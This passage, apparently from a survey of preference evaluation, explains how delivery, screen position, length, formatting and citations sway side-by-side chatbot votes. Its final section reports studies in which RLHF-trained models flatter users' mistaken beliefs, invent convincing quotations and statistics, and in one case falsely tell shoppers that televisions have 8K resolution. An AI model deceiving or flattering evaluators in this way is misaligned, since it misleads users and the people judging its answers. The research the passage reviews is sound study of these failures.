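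Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used these draws as an experiment. The public data show which answers were replays but not when a stored answer was available, so the researchers worked that out from the logs. They found 11,699 answers from between 16 March and 18 May that could have been replays, and 65% of them were. Some prompts and models had more replays than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading, but within the same model and prompt, replays were unrelated to the time of day, the visitor's experience with the site or the side of the screen. Of all the replays in that period, 93% matched an earlier fresh answer word for word.

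Replays won 22% of the 474 decisive votes in which the other answer was fresh. The researchers compared votes on the same prompt, adjusted for the week and the pair of models, and estimated that being replayed lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. The standard error was 4.4 points, so the true penalty is probably between 17 and 34 points.

The team could also compare the same text under both kinds of delivery, since a replay repeats an answer that an earlier visitor had watched appear. The 265 texts with decisive votes in both forms won 57% of their votes when fresh and 29% as replays. That is a Bradley–Terry gap of about 1.2 points, compared with at most 0.1 between successive versions of Meta's characters. Delivery wasn't randomized, because the fresh showing always came before the replay, typically by about an hour. But the wording was identical, so it can't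 explain the gap.

Visitors can attach reasons to their votes, and they described the replays as worse in substance:

| Reason given | Replay against fresh, same prompt | Replay against fresh, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 points | −23.2 points |
| Superficial | +12.7 points | +12.2 points |
| Incorrect | +8.0 points | +7.0 points |

Arriving sooner doesn't make a text less correct, so either people read the replays less carefully, or they had already made their choice and then picked a respectable reason for it. The reasons are optional and submitted with the vote, so they can't show which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues suggest asking readers how likely one specific, checkable claim is to be true before asking what they think of the answer.

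The prompts are the main limit on how far the result generalizes. Replays occur only when several people type the same prompt, such as a question about the capital of France or an exercise set in class, so someone with a unique question would never have received one. Ten prompts account for 62% of the answers that could have been replays. Still, more than half of the votes were on pairs whose answers averaged over 1,500 characters, and the estimated penalty for those pairs was 48 points. For answers under 300 characters, it was 19 points with a standard error of 10, so it is unclear how much delivery matters for something as short as a spreadsheet formula. A separate test found no clear trend with length.

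### Why an instant answer might lose

Termignon and colleagues, who described the site's design, had suggested the opposite, that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable. One explanation for the result is that people give credit for work they can see. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Buell and Norton in which users of simulated travel sites valued identical results more when they watched the search in progress. Another explanation is that text is easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace, and that showing it all at once encourages skimming.

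The replays changed the speed, the gradual appearance of the text and the time available for reading all at once, so it's impossible to tell from the votes which of these mattered. The researchers propose an experiment to find out. Everyone would see the same answer on the same schedule, but the researchers would tell half the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how hard the model worked. If knowing this weakened the effect, people had been judging how much effort the model seemed to make.

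A half-written answer on the other side of the screen may also have drawn attention away from the replay. That can't be the whole cause, because replays did worse even when both answers were replays. Answers in all-fresh conversations got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate for replays was 1.4 percentage points lower when both answers were replays and 3.0 points lower when the other answer was fresh.

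For a developer, it matters whether one model's answers are replays more often than the other's. Suppose two models are equally good, but the site replays half of one model's answers and none of the other's. At the 22% win rate from the experiment, the first model would win

½ × 50% + ½ × 22% = 36%

of its decisive votes, a Bradley–Terry gap of nearly 0.6 points. Swapping the sides at random would not help, because the delivery moves with the answer. A reward model trained on these votes sees only the text, so it would mark down whatever distinguishes the first model's writing. To avoid this, a developer can show both answers at the same pace, or at least record how each one arrived.

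### Slower answers

Making users wait may not itself improve an answer's chances. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared answers that were all fresh but took different amounts of time. Hard questions, long answers and reasoning models are all slow, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the wait with that of the content. They first measured how much longer each answer took than was usual for that model in that month, given its length and the amount of reasoning. They then used only the part of the delay that they could predict from how slowly the same model was answering other visitors on the same day, because a busy provider slows everyone's answers, whatever they ask.

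Slower answers had no detectable advantage. In 80,205 decisive votes, the estimated effect of doubling the wait ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. This is consistent with both explanations of the replay penalty, since a slow answer still appears gradually on screen. It doesn't show what happens when the delay comes before the first word. In a laboratory study by Tan and colleagues, which the paper discusses, people who waited 2 seconds for an answer to begin rated it as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds.

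Longer waits made visitors less likely to ask a second question. Across 324,029 conversations, 23.1% of visitors asked one, and doubling the wait for the first answers lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop came from very long waits. Visitors continued about equally often after waits anywhere between 10 and 40 seconds, while those in the slowest tenth, who typically waited 111 seconds, were 3.6 percentage points less likely to continue than those in the fastest tenth.

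The same team found a similar pattern in WildChat, where people use ChatGPT without comparing or rating anything. In nearly 4.4 million replies, doubling the wait was associated with a drop of about 0.9 percentage points in the chance that the user sent another message, from an average of 39.2%. Most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest tenth, perhaps because WildChat's replies were much quicker overall. When the researchers relied only on hourly congestion at OpenAI, the effect was clear for GPT-3.5 but not for the GPT-4 generation of models.

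When both answers are slow, side-by-side choices can't show whether the wait discourages users from asking more questions. If two test versions of an assistant each take two minutes to answer, users will pick the better answer, but the preference pair won't show that some of them gave up on their next question. To measure this, a developer would have to give different users different waiting times and compare how often they continue. Even that measure is imperfect, because a user who got the right answer at the first attempt also has no reason to send another message.

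Waiting can also affect who votes. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for a popular code editor that offers programmers two completions of the code they are writing, each from a different model. The extension shows both only when the slower one is ready, so neither gains an advantage by appearing first. But the longer the pair took, the more often programmers accepted neither and kept typing. The team responded by choosing faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. On compar:IA, where people came to compare answers rather than to write code, congestion had no detectable effect on whether they voted.

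### What people read before they choose

Which part of an answer people read can affect whether they prefer it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used ordinary webcams to track where people looked as they read. They paid crowd workers to choose a topic they wanted to learn about and ask at least three questions on it. In 695 of the tasks, the workers saw answers from two models side by side and said which they preferred. Software estimated ten times a second where they were looking and where the mouse was. The researchers kept the data from 59 of the 83 workers and dropped the rest for poor tracking and weak summaries of what they had read.

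On average, the workers gave most attention to the early part of an answer. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer. In the left-hand answer they looked more at the end of the first line and the beginning of the next few, and they moved through the text faster. Individuals differed widely, and some barely read the answers. If product users read like this, an error near the end of a long answer will lose it fewer votes than the same error in the opening sentence. The study didn't test that directly, and its workers mostly saw answers that had no obvious errors and covered topics they knew little about.

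Reading behaviour predicted the choice better than the text did. Models given only the question and the two answers predicted the preferred one about 55% of the time, barely above chance. A statistical model that used mouse and gaze records reached 64%. The most useful measures were how long people spent on each answer and how far they read. Accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse data and to 63% without the gaze data. For long answers, the mouse largely followed the eyes because people had to move it into the box to scroll.

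The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. Using every measurement gave 61%. It is also unclear whether people keep reading an answer because they like it or come to like it because they have read more of it.

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO, and had GPT-4.1 mini grade the results out of 10. Training on predictions from mouse movements raised the average grade by 0.35, compared with 0.11 for training on the workers' stated choices. This suggests that a record of how someone read an answer could help separate considered choices from hasty ones. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the predictions included confidence levels that the training could use, and the stated choices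 didn't. Adding the gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions more accurate.

Companies could collect mouse movements from every user without asking anything. The researchers warn that their own results may encourage this without users' consent.

### Left, right, top and bottom

People in arenas hardly favour either side, even though they read the two sides differently. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, counted 137,293 decisive French-language votes on compar:IA, enough to detect a lean of half a percentage point, and the answer in position A won 49.94% of them. They note that such a figure is expected from the dataset's balanced construction, so it may partly reflect how the team assigned the labels A and B. The replay study is a more direct check, but its sample is much smaller. Among conversations where either answer could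 have been a replay, the left answer won 50% of decisive votes when both were fresh and 49% when both were replays.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports the same for another collection of comparisons with randomly ordered answers, where people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. The three language models that judged the same pairs all chose the second answer more often than the first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. A developer who uses a model instead of users to judge answers may therefore add a bias the users didn't have.

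Paid annotators slightly favoured the second answer in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of comparisons from NVIDIA. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and in the rest their judgements cancelled out. Excluding those, they preferred the second answer in 53% of tasks.

Wang and colleagues give two possible reasons. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or the answer that annotators read last may have made a stronger impression. The second answer won 56% of the slight preferences but only about 52% of the stronger ones. This looks more like a habit of choosing the second answer in close cases than a difference in quality, which should also have won the second answer more of the stronger preferences. The annotators' separate helpfulness scores also tend to support this explanation, but they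 can't confirm it because the same people gave them with the answers in the same order.

Programmers using the code editor extension favored one position far more strongly. The two completions appear one above the other, and Tab accepts the top one while Shift-Tab accepts the bottom one. Chi and colleagues randomized their order, and users took the top one 86% of the time.

The median user took 6 seconds to accept the top completion, which is too long for someone pressing Tab out of habit. Accepting the bottom one took 9 seconds, and longer when the two completions were similar, whereas similarity made no difference to the time for the top one. This is consistent with people reading the top completion first, accepting it if it is good enough, and looking closely at the other only if it isn't. If so, a choice of the top completion more often means that it was good enough than that it was better,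 although both are recorded the same way. Chat assistants rarely make one choice easier than the other in this way, so the 86% shouldn't be applied to them, but it does show how much an interface can affect choices when users want to get on with their work.

### What random placement can and can't do

Random placement keeps a strong lean from favouring any one model, but it doesn't recover the information that the lean destroys. In Bradley–Terry terms, position adds a bonus b to whichever completion is on top:

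P(top wins) = σ(r(top) − r(bottom) + b)

If two equally good completions split 86% to 14% in favor of the top one, the top position's bonus, b, is about 1.8. A completion that would win 70% of the time if position didn't matter then wins 93% on top and 28% at the bottom, or 60.5% on average. The better completion still comes out ahead, but by about half the margin, so the developer needs more votes to be sure of it. Estimating b along with the scores would restore the full gap, as long as the bonus is the same for every user and every pair. Chi and colleagues fitted their main ranking without such a term, so it probably understates the gaps between models.

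None of this corrects an individual preference pair. If the user accepted the top completion, the developer can't know whether the same person would have accepted it at the bottom. An even split between left and right doesn't guarantee that users judged the answers either. If a fifth of users always click left, another fifth always click right, and the rest judge carefully, the totals will show no lean, although 40% of the clicks don't depend on the answers.

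To detect this, a researcher has to show the same pair again with the sides swapped. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of answers in ten Indian languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons in reverse order, and on average people's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. The clickers in the example would have scored about 60% on single votes. But each verdict in the study was the majority vote of three paid annotators, which hides some individual slips. A product could occasionally swap the sides for different users who send the same prompt, but few users would tolerate judging the same pair twice.

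When a user regenerates an answer, the order can't be randomised because the old answer always comes first. A developer could then show the two answers side by side and randomise their positions, but the user would still know the old answer and have already found a reason to replace it.

If the new answer takes the place of the top completion in the formula, b includes both any advantage of being read last and the advantage the new answer has because people retry poor answers. The 75% win rate under the median rule comes entirely from people retrying poor answers, but users who retry at random and strongly favour whatever they read last could produce the same figure. Collecting more retries would make the estimate of b more precise but wouldn't separate the two advantages.

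To separate them, a developer could show some users two answers one after the other, in random order, without waiting for them to request a retry, and ask which is better. That would measure the effect of reading an answer last. That effect might still differ for people who pressed "Try again", because they started reading the second answer hoping for something better.

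## How length, formatting and citations change the choice

A developer can show two answers at the same pace and randomise which side each appears on, but can't match their length or formatting without rewriting them.

Users choose longer answers far more often than shorter ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the company's chat application, which occasionally interrupts a conversation with a side-by-side choice, much as ChatGPT does. Users chose an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than its rival 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter 20% of the time. Most of the remaining cases were presumably ties. An answer with 1,500 more words may also cover more of the question, so this doesn't prove that users like length for its own sake.

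### Style control

The research group that started Chatbot Arena proposed a correction called style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here β(A) and β(B) are the scores of the models that wrote the answers. Each z is the difference between the answers in one feature, such as length, and its γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. Because all the β and γ values are fitted together, the gap between two models' β scores estimates how often people would prefer one to the other if their answers had the same length and formatting.

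LMSYS used four features: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). It then rescaled the results so that one unit of z is one standard deviation, a typical difference.

Suppose model F writes friendly explanations, model T writes one-line answers, and F wins 60% of the votes between them, a score gap of 0.41. If F's answers are typically one standard deviation longer and γ for length is 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 of the gap. The remaining 0.16 means F would win 54% of votes at equal length. If F's answers were two standard deviations longer, the adjusted gap would be −0.09 and T would rank higher.

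The regression estimates γ mostly from how the same models' answers vary from prompt to prompt. If F's answers were always longer than T's by exactly the same amount, votes between the two models could not separate the effect of F's quality from the effect of its answers' extra length.

In LMSYS's 2024 regression of Chatbot Arena votes, length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, meaning that an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes against an otherwise equal one. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were about 0.03 or less. They were roughly two to four times as large when LMSYS left length out, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. Adjusting for both length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from sixth place to eighteenth and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

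Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. It has also extended the method to control for the sentiment of an answer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has been shown without style control by default since August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons. It found that users in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to, so in May 2026 it added a term for each bias alongside its style terms. Comparisons in assistant products also interrupt a conversation, so they may have the same biases.

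### Bold text and varied words on compar:IA

Zilinskas and colleagues applied style control to the 137,293 decisive French votes on compar:IA. They measured only the text a visitor could see when voting, and added measures of language to those of length and formatting. The table gives the increase in the odds of winning that went with one standard deviation more of each feature:

| Feature | By itself | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
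|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Odds are wins divided by losses, so 19% higher odds would raise a 50% win rate to 54%, and 11% higher odds would raise it to about 53%. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes because some answers lacked a language measurement. On that smaller set, the estimate for bold text was 20.4% rather than 19.0% before length and language were added, and adding them cut it nearly in half.

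Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. Unlike formatting, it hardly depends on the answer's length. Its association with winning remained when the team excluded function words or capitalised words, but that association may partly reflect specific, on-topic terms, which would be a matter of content. Standard readability scores added almost nothing.

Length seems to matter less here than on Chatbot Arena, and bold text more, but the coefficients are not directly comparable. Zilinskas and colleagues used absolute differences, so 20 extra tokens count the same between two short answers as between two long ones. They also included the share of distinct words in the whole answer, which falls as a text grows, so it probably absorbed part of the effect of length. When they analyzed shorter answers separately, one standard deviation of extra length was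 associated with 44.6% higher odds of being chosen, compared with 6.3% for longer answers.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the study's 116 models by at least ten places, although the adjusted and raw scores still agreed closely overall, with a correlation of 0.93. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. compar:IA's public ranking, which applies its own style control by default, showed similar shifts in July 2026. Turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

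### Citations that do not support the claim

Answers that draw on a web search have another visible feature, the citation. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks on a version of Chatbot Arena where all the models could search the web. They added citations to the Bradley–Terry regression the same way LMSYS had added length.

Answers with more citations won more often. The coefficient was 0.209, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 55%. Length had a coefficient of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 on factual lookups, where people may want little more than a date or a name.

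The researchers then used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and label the page cited for each claim as supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly equal coefficients, 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant citations pointed to loosely related pages, and others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the source.

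The simplest explanation is that voters notice the citations but rarely open them. Answers that make more claims can also include more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational.

A further test suggests that search is useful even when users can't see the sources. The team entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without search, and hid the citations so they couldn't influence the vote. Across 544 comparisons, the two versions did about equally well overall, but users preferred the version with search for factual lookups. For tasks such as rewriting a text, they slightly preferred the version without search, which often used lists and headings, but this preference could be due to chance.

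Voters also cared about which sources an answer cited. With the number of citations held fixed, answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Some of the losing answers the researchers read cited Wikipedia pages that were too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent events, so voters seem to have judged those sources sensibly.

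### Does style control remove bias or quality?

The case against style control is that good answers often need length and structure. Instructions for assembling a bookcase are easier to follow as a numbered list and, as LMSYS itself noted, a reasoning model that shows its steps may give answers that are both longer and more often right. In the compar:IA data, people also seemed to reward formatting where it was useful. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of being chosen in coding tasks but 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks, although the researchers sorted the tasks with a rough keyword search.

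The argument for controlling for features such as formatting is that a model can produce them without better content. Scale AI took the answers of OpenAI's o3 directly from the API, and they often had no formatting. When Scale AI controlled for formatting, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. Asking for formatting in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation, might have raised its rank as much. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* lets developers choose the system prompt for a model that enters the ranking, so they could request more bold text without improving the model.

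The votes can't settle this, however many there are. Suppose users respond to a standard deviation of length itself with strength δ, and answers that much longer also tend to have better content, worth λ points. The regression includes length but not the quality of the content, so it estimates roughly

γ = δ + λ

A γ of 0.25 could be all bias (δ = 0.25), all quality (λ = 0.25) or any mixture of the two. In the earlier example, style control reduced F's win rate from 60% to 54%. If half of γ reflected better content, the fair win rate would be 57%, and if all of it did, the fair win rate would be 60%.

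Refusals are one way λ can arise. A refusal is short and plain, and it usually loses because it doesn't help the user. Unless the regression has a separate term for refusals, it attributes part of that loss to the reply's short length and lack of formatting.

When Scale AI added loading time to its regression, it found that slower answers won more often, but this may be because slower models give better answers. The compar:IA study of waiting times avoided this problem and found no advantage for slower answers.

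Zilinskas and colleagues also checked the rankings against tests that don't depend on votes. Adjusting for formatting did not bring the ranking closer to the models' measured capabilities, as would be expected if formatting were only a bias. For the 38 models also in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks the team used, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

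This is weak evidence against the idea that adjusted rankings measure capability better. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved a long way on the public ranking, were not among the models matched with the index. Most of the benchmarks also test difficult science, mathematics or programming, whereas a compar:IA visitor may want help with a letter.

### When the conversation continues

In the full model, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning the vote when visitors voted after one prompt, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. For headers, the increase in odds fell from 8.6% to 3.5%. The changes for length and vocabulary variety were small enough that they could be due to chance.

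One explanation is that formatting matters most when people know little else about a model. After several exchanges, they have also seen whether it follows instructions and accepts corrections. But visitors choose whether to continue, so those who do may ask different questions or be more patient.

The way the study counts formatting may also contribute, because it adds up the bold passages in all the answers before the vote. Ten extra bold passages stand out in a single answer but are hardly noticeable across five, and the regression treats both as the same difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because the study added up length in the same way and the association for length fell much less.

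If product users behave similarly, a developer should trust side-by-side choices less at the start of a conversation than after several exchanges. A typical formula question ends after one answer, so there may be no later choice to use.

### Restyling the same answer

An experiment could measure δ directly by changing an answer's style while keeping its content. For example, an arena could take comparisons in which both answers use bold text and remove the bold from one at random. If bold text makes no difference, the stripped answers will win half of the decisive votes. If they win only 46%, about 1,200 votes would be enough to detect the effect four times out of five. On average, compar:IA has collected more votes than that each week. In 2024 LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues have since called for them too.

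Length is harder to test because cutting an answer usually removes information. Researchers could add sentences that repeat what the answer already says, but this would measure the effect of padding, not of a fuller explanation. Citations are easier to test because an arena's operators could leave the text alone, randomly replace some links with irrelevant ones, and tell voters afterwards which links they had changed.

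In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. They reported a worrying bias in how these judges rated answers with factual errors. Because the study varies what is wrong with an answer, it can show which flaws people tolerate, but not how much the same correct answer gains from better formatting.

Using language models instead of voters would make restyling experiments cheaper, but the results might not apply to people. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites research in which model judges often favoured pleasing answers over factual substance. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* reports that, on Reddit questions about academic life, people tended to prefer shorter, more informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones.

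Even if bold text clearly affected votes, voters could be right to prefer it. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. A user who finds the formula faster because it is in bold benefits, even though the words are the same. The experiment would therefore also have to measure what people do with the answer, such as whether they copy the right formula and how long they take.

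## Whether training on quick judgements favours appeal over correctness

Bold text, length and citations can make an answer more appealing without making it right. A model trained on quick choices might therefore learn to favour appeal over correctness. This won't necessarily happen, because some users check answers and the correct answer is often also the more appealing one.

### A threshold for checking

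Suppose that one of two answers is correct and the other is wrong. With probability d, the user checks them and picks the correct one. Otherwise the user picks whichever looks better, which is the correct one with probability a. The correct answer then wins with probability

P(correct wins) = d + (1 − d)a

Say a is 0.4, so that the wrong answer looks better slightly more often than the correct one. If 30% of users check, the correct answer wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of the votes. If only 10% check, it wins 46%, and a reward model fitted to many such votes will score the wrong answer higher. The lean reverses where the formula equals one half, which is at

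d = (1 − 2a) / (2 − 2a)

or 1/6 in this example.

| How often the correct answer looks better (a) | Share of users who must check for it to win half the votes |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | None |
| 40% | 17% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 44% |
| Never | 50% |

So if more than half of users check, the correct answer wins however bad it looks. If a is above one half, it wins even if nobody checks. When mistakes are easy to see, a is probably above one half in most cases. For example, a formula with a missing bracket produces an error message, and a bad translation often reads badly. The wrong answer is more appealing when it is simpler than the right one, or is what the user hoped to hear.

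The formula assumes that users who check always pick the correct answer. If they do so only 80% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 17% to 25%. People probably also check suspicious answers more often than polished ones, so d may be lowest for mistakes in the most polished answers.

It also covers only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. When both are right or both are wrong, checking doesn't separate them, so users choose the more appealing one. If only one pair in five contains a right and a wrong answer, the reward model learns only about appeal from the other four. Training can then make all the policy's answers more appealing, including the wrong ones. As wrong answers look better, a falls, and more users have to check to keep the correct answer ahead.

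### From a small lean to a large change

Training can magnify the small disadvantage implied by a 46% win rate. In the Bradley–Terry model, the correct answer scores 0.16 points lower. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, as in the earlier DPO example, the policy that best balances reward against drift multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−1.6), or about 0.2. If the starting model was right half the time on such a prompt, the trained model is right 17% of the time. With the 58% win rate, accuracy would instead rise from 50% to 96%.

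Real training may not reach these limits, which assume that all the correct answers to a prompt have the same score. The result also depends on how accurate the model was before training. If it was right 99% of the time, the same 46% win rate lowers that only to 95%, because the model rarely writes the wrong answer that the votes favour.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general version of this for prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. Light training makes the policy agree with the user more often if the agreeing answers it would write score higher on average than the correcting ones.

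Agreeing answers can win most of the votes and still have a lower average score than corrections. Suppose they beat nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but lose 99% of the time to the tenth, which is unusually clear. They win 54% of the votes overall, but the corrections' average score is about 0.1 points higher because the one large loss affects the average more than the nine narrow wins. Light training would then reduce agreement. This gives some reason for optimism about quick votes, provided the policy sometimes writes a correction clear enough to win decisively.

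Shapira and colleagues tested how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the researchers scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

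So the reward models favoured truthful answers on most prompts. The researchers conjecture that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as product users do, but did not test this.

### How often people notice errors

No one has directly measured d for ChatGPT's side-by-side choices. The best-known early evidence on whether people notice errors comes from a 2023 study by Kabir and others, which compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with those on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are long.

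In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. In a pilot with 21 people, each participant saw one answer that broke a stated requirement and one that misreported its source. Six participants caught the broken requirement, and one caught the misreported source. If these rates were values of d and a were 0.4, the correct answer would win 57% of the votes against the first kind of mistake and 43% against the second.

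The main study had 180 participants and used only errors that broke a requirement, because the pilot suggested that too few people would notice the factual errors. Participants could find each mistake by comparing the answer with their instructions. Half of them first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. This half was more satisfied and felt better understood than the other half, but spent less time reviewing the answers and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the questions had covered than in one they had not. A new feature can therefore please users while lowering d.

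Of the 180, 143 had said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when working with AI. They also expected a small bonus for careful work, so ordinary users may check less. On the other hand, some participants may have noticed a mistake and accepted the answer anyway. They also saw one answer at a time, whereas two answers that disagree show the user that one may be wrong. The person with the spreadsheet can see that the formulas differ, but not which one skips the zeros.

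Fluent writing and citations can also hide factual errors from evaluators, according to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which describes three rounds of human evaluation of several language models. Programmers who can run the code do better. In BigCodeArena, voters seemed to be wrong in only about 9% of cases. A single value of d would therefore not suit every kind of question.

### Persuading real evaluators

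Wen and colleagues tested whether training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. For the story task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

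Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering, and ten students who knew Python, then judged answers from before and after training. The readers had the story and three minutes for each answer, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
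|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three. The trained models invented more believable quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the slips that evaluators look for first. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more, so they weren't being lazy.

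The study set time limits only for the people who judged the finished models. Those whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, although the study is often described as training on hurried judgements.

A later check of the code found a different problem. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, led by Aaryan Chandna with support from Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the story, so d was zero in the checking formula. Because the policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the policy could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and Fluri repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

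They then ran the experiment again with the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as it had in their replication of the original experiment. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost improvement, but perhaps not the whole difference between the two results.

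Wen's team regards the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators can't read everything either. That fairly describes a user who votes without opening the source, but it applies much less to a policy that can't see the text it is asked about. The reanalysis is also limited, because it covers only one of the three rewards, has no human evaluators, and uses Llama 3.1, which is itself a model from 2024. About a third of the programming tasks were also missing part of their text, and nobody has rerun that experiment with the full descriptions.

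The human results still matter, because evaluators who could check the facts in the stories were also convinced by arguments the policy had learned from a judge without the stories. But the corrected run makes it doubtful that ordinary training on human preferences has this effect whenever judges are imperfect. When the reward model had access to the evidence, training on general human preferences was enough to improve accuracy.

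### Ratings before and after the consequences

Another experiment, in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), deliberately withheld facts from the person rating the chatbot. The researchers built a shop in which the chatbot could see the price and features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, would rely on the chatbot's word, buy one and rate the service. The researchers compared training on ratings given straight after the conversation with training on ratings given once the customer knew whether the purchase met the requirement. They call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

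The researchers used a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to simulate the customers and outcomes for training. For the final test, they recruited 200 real people, split evenly between two versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B. Real utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
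|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. A developer who compared the two by immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. In one training example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

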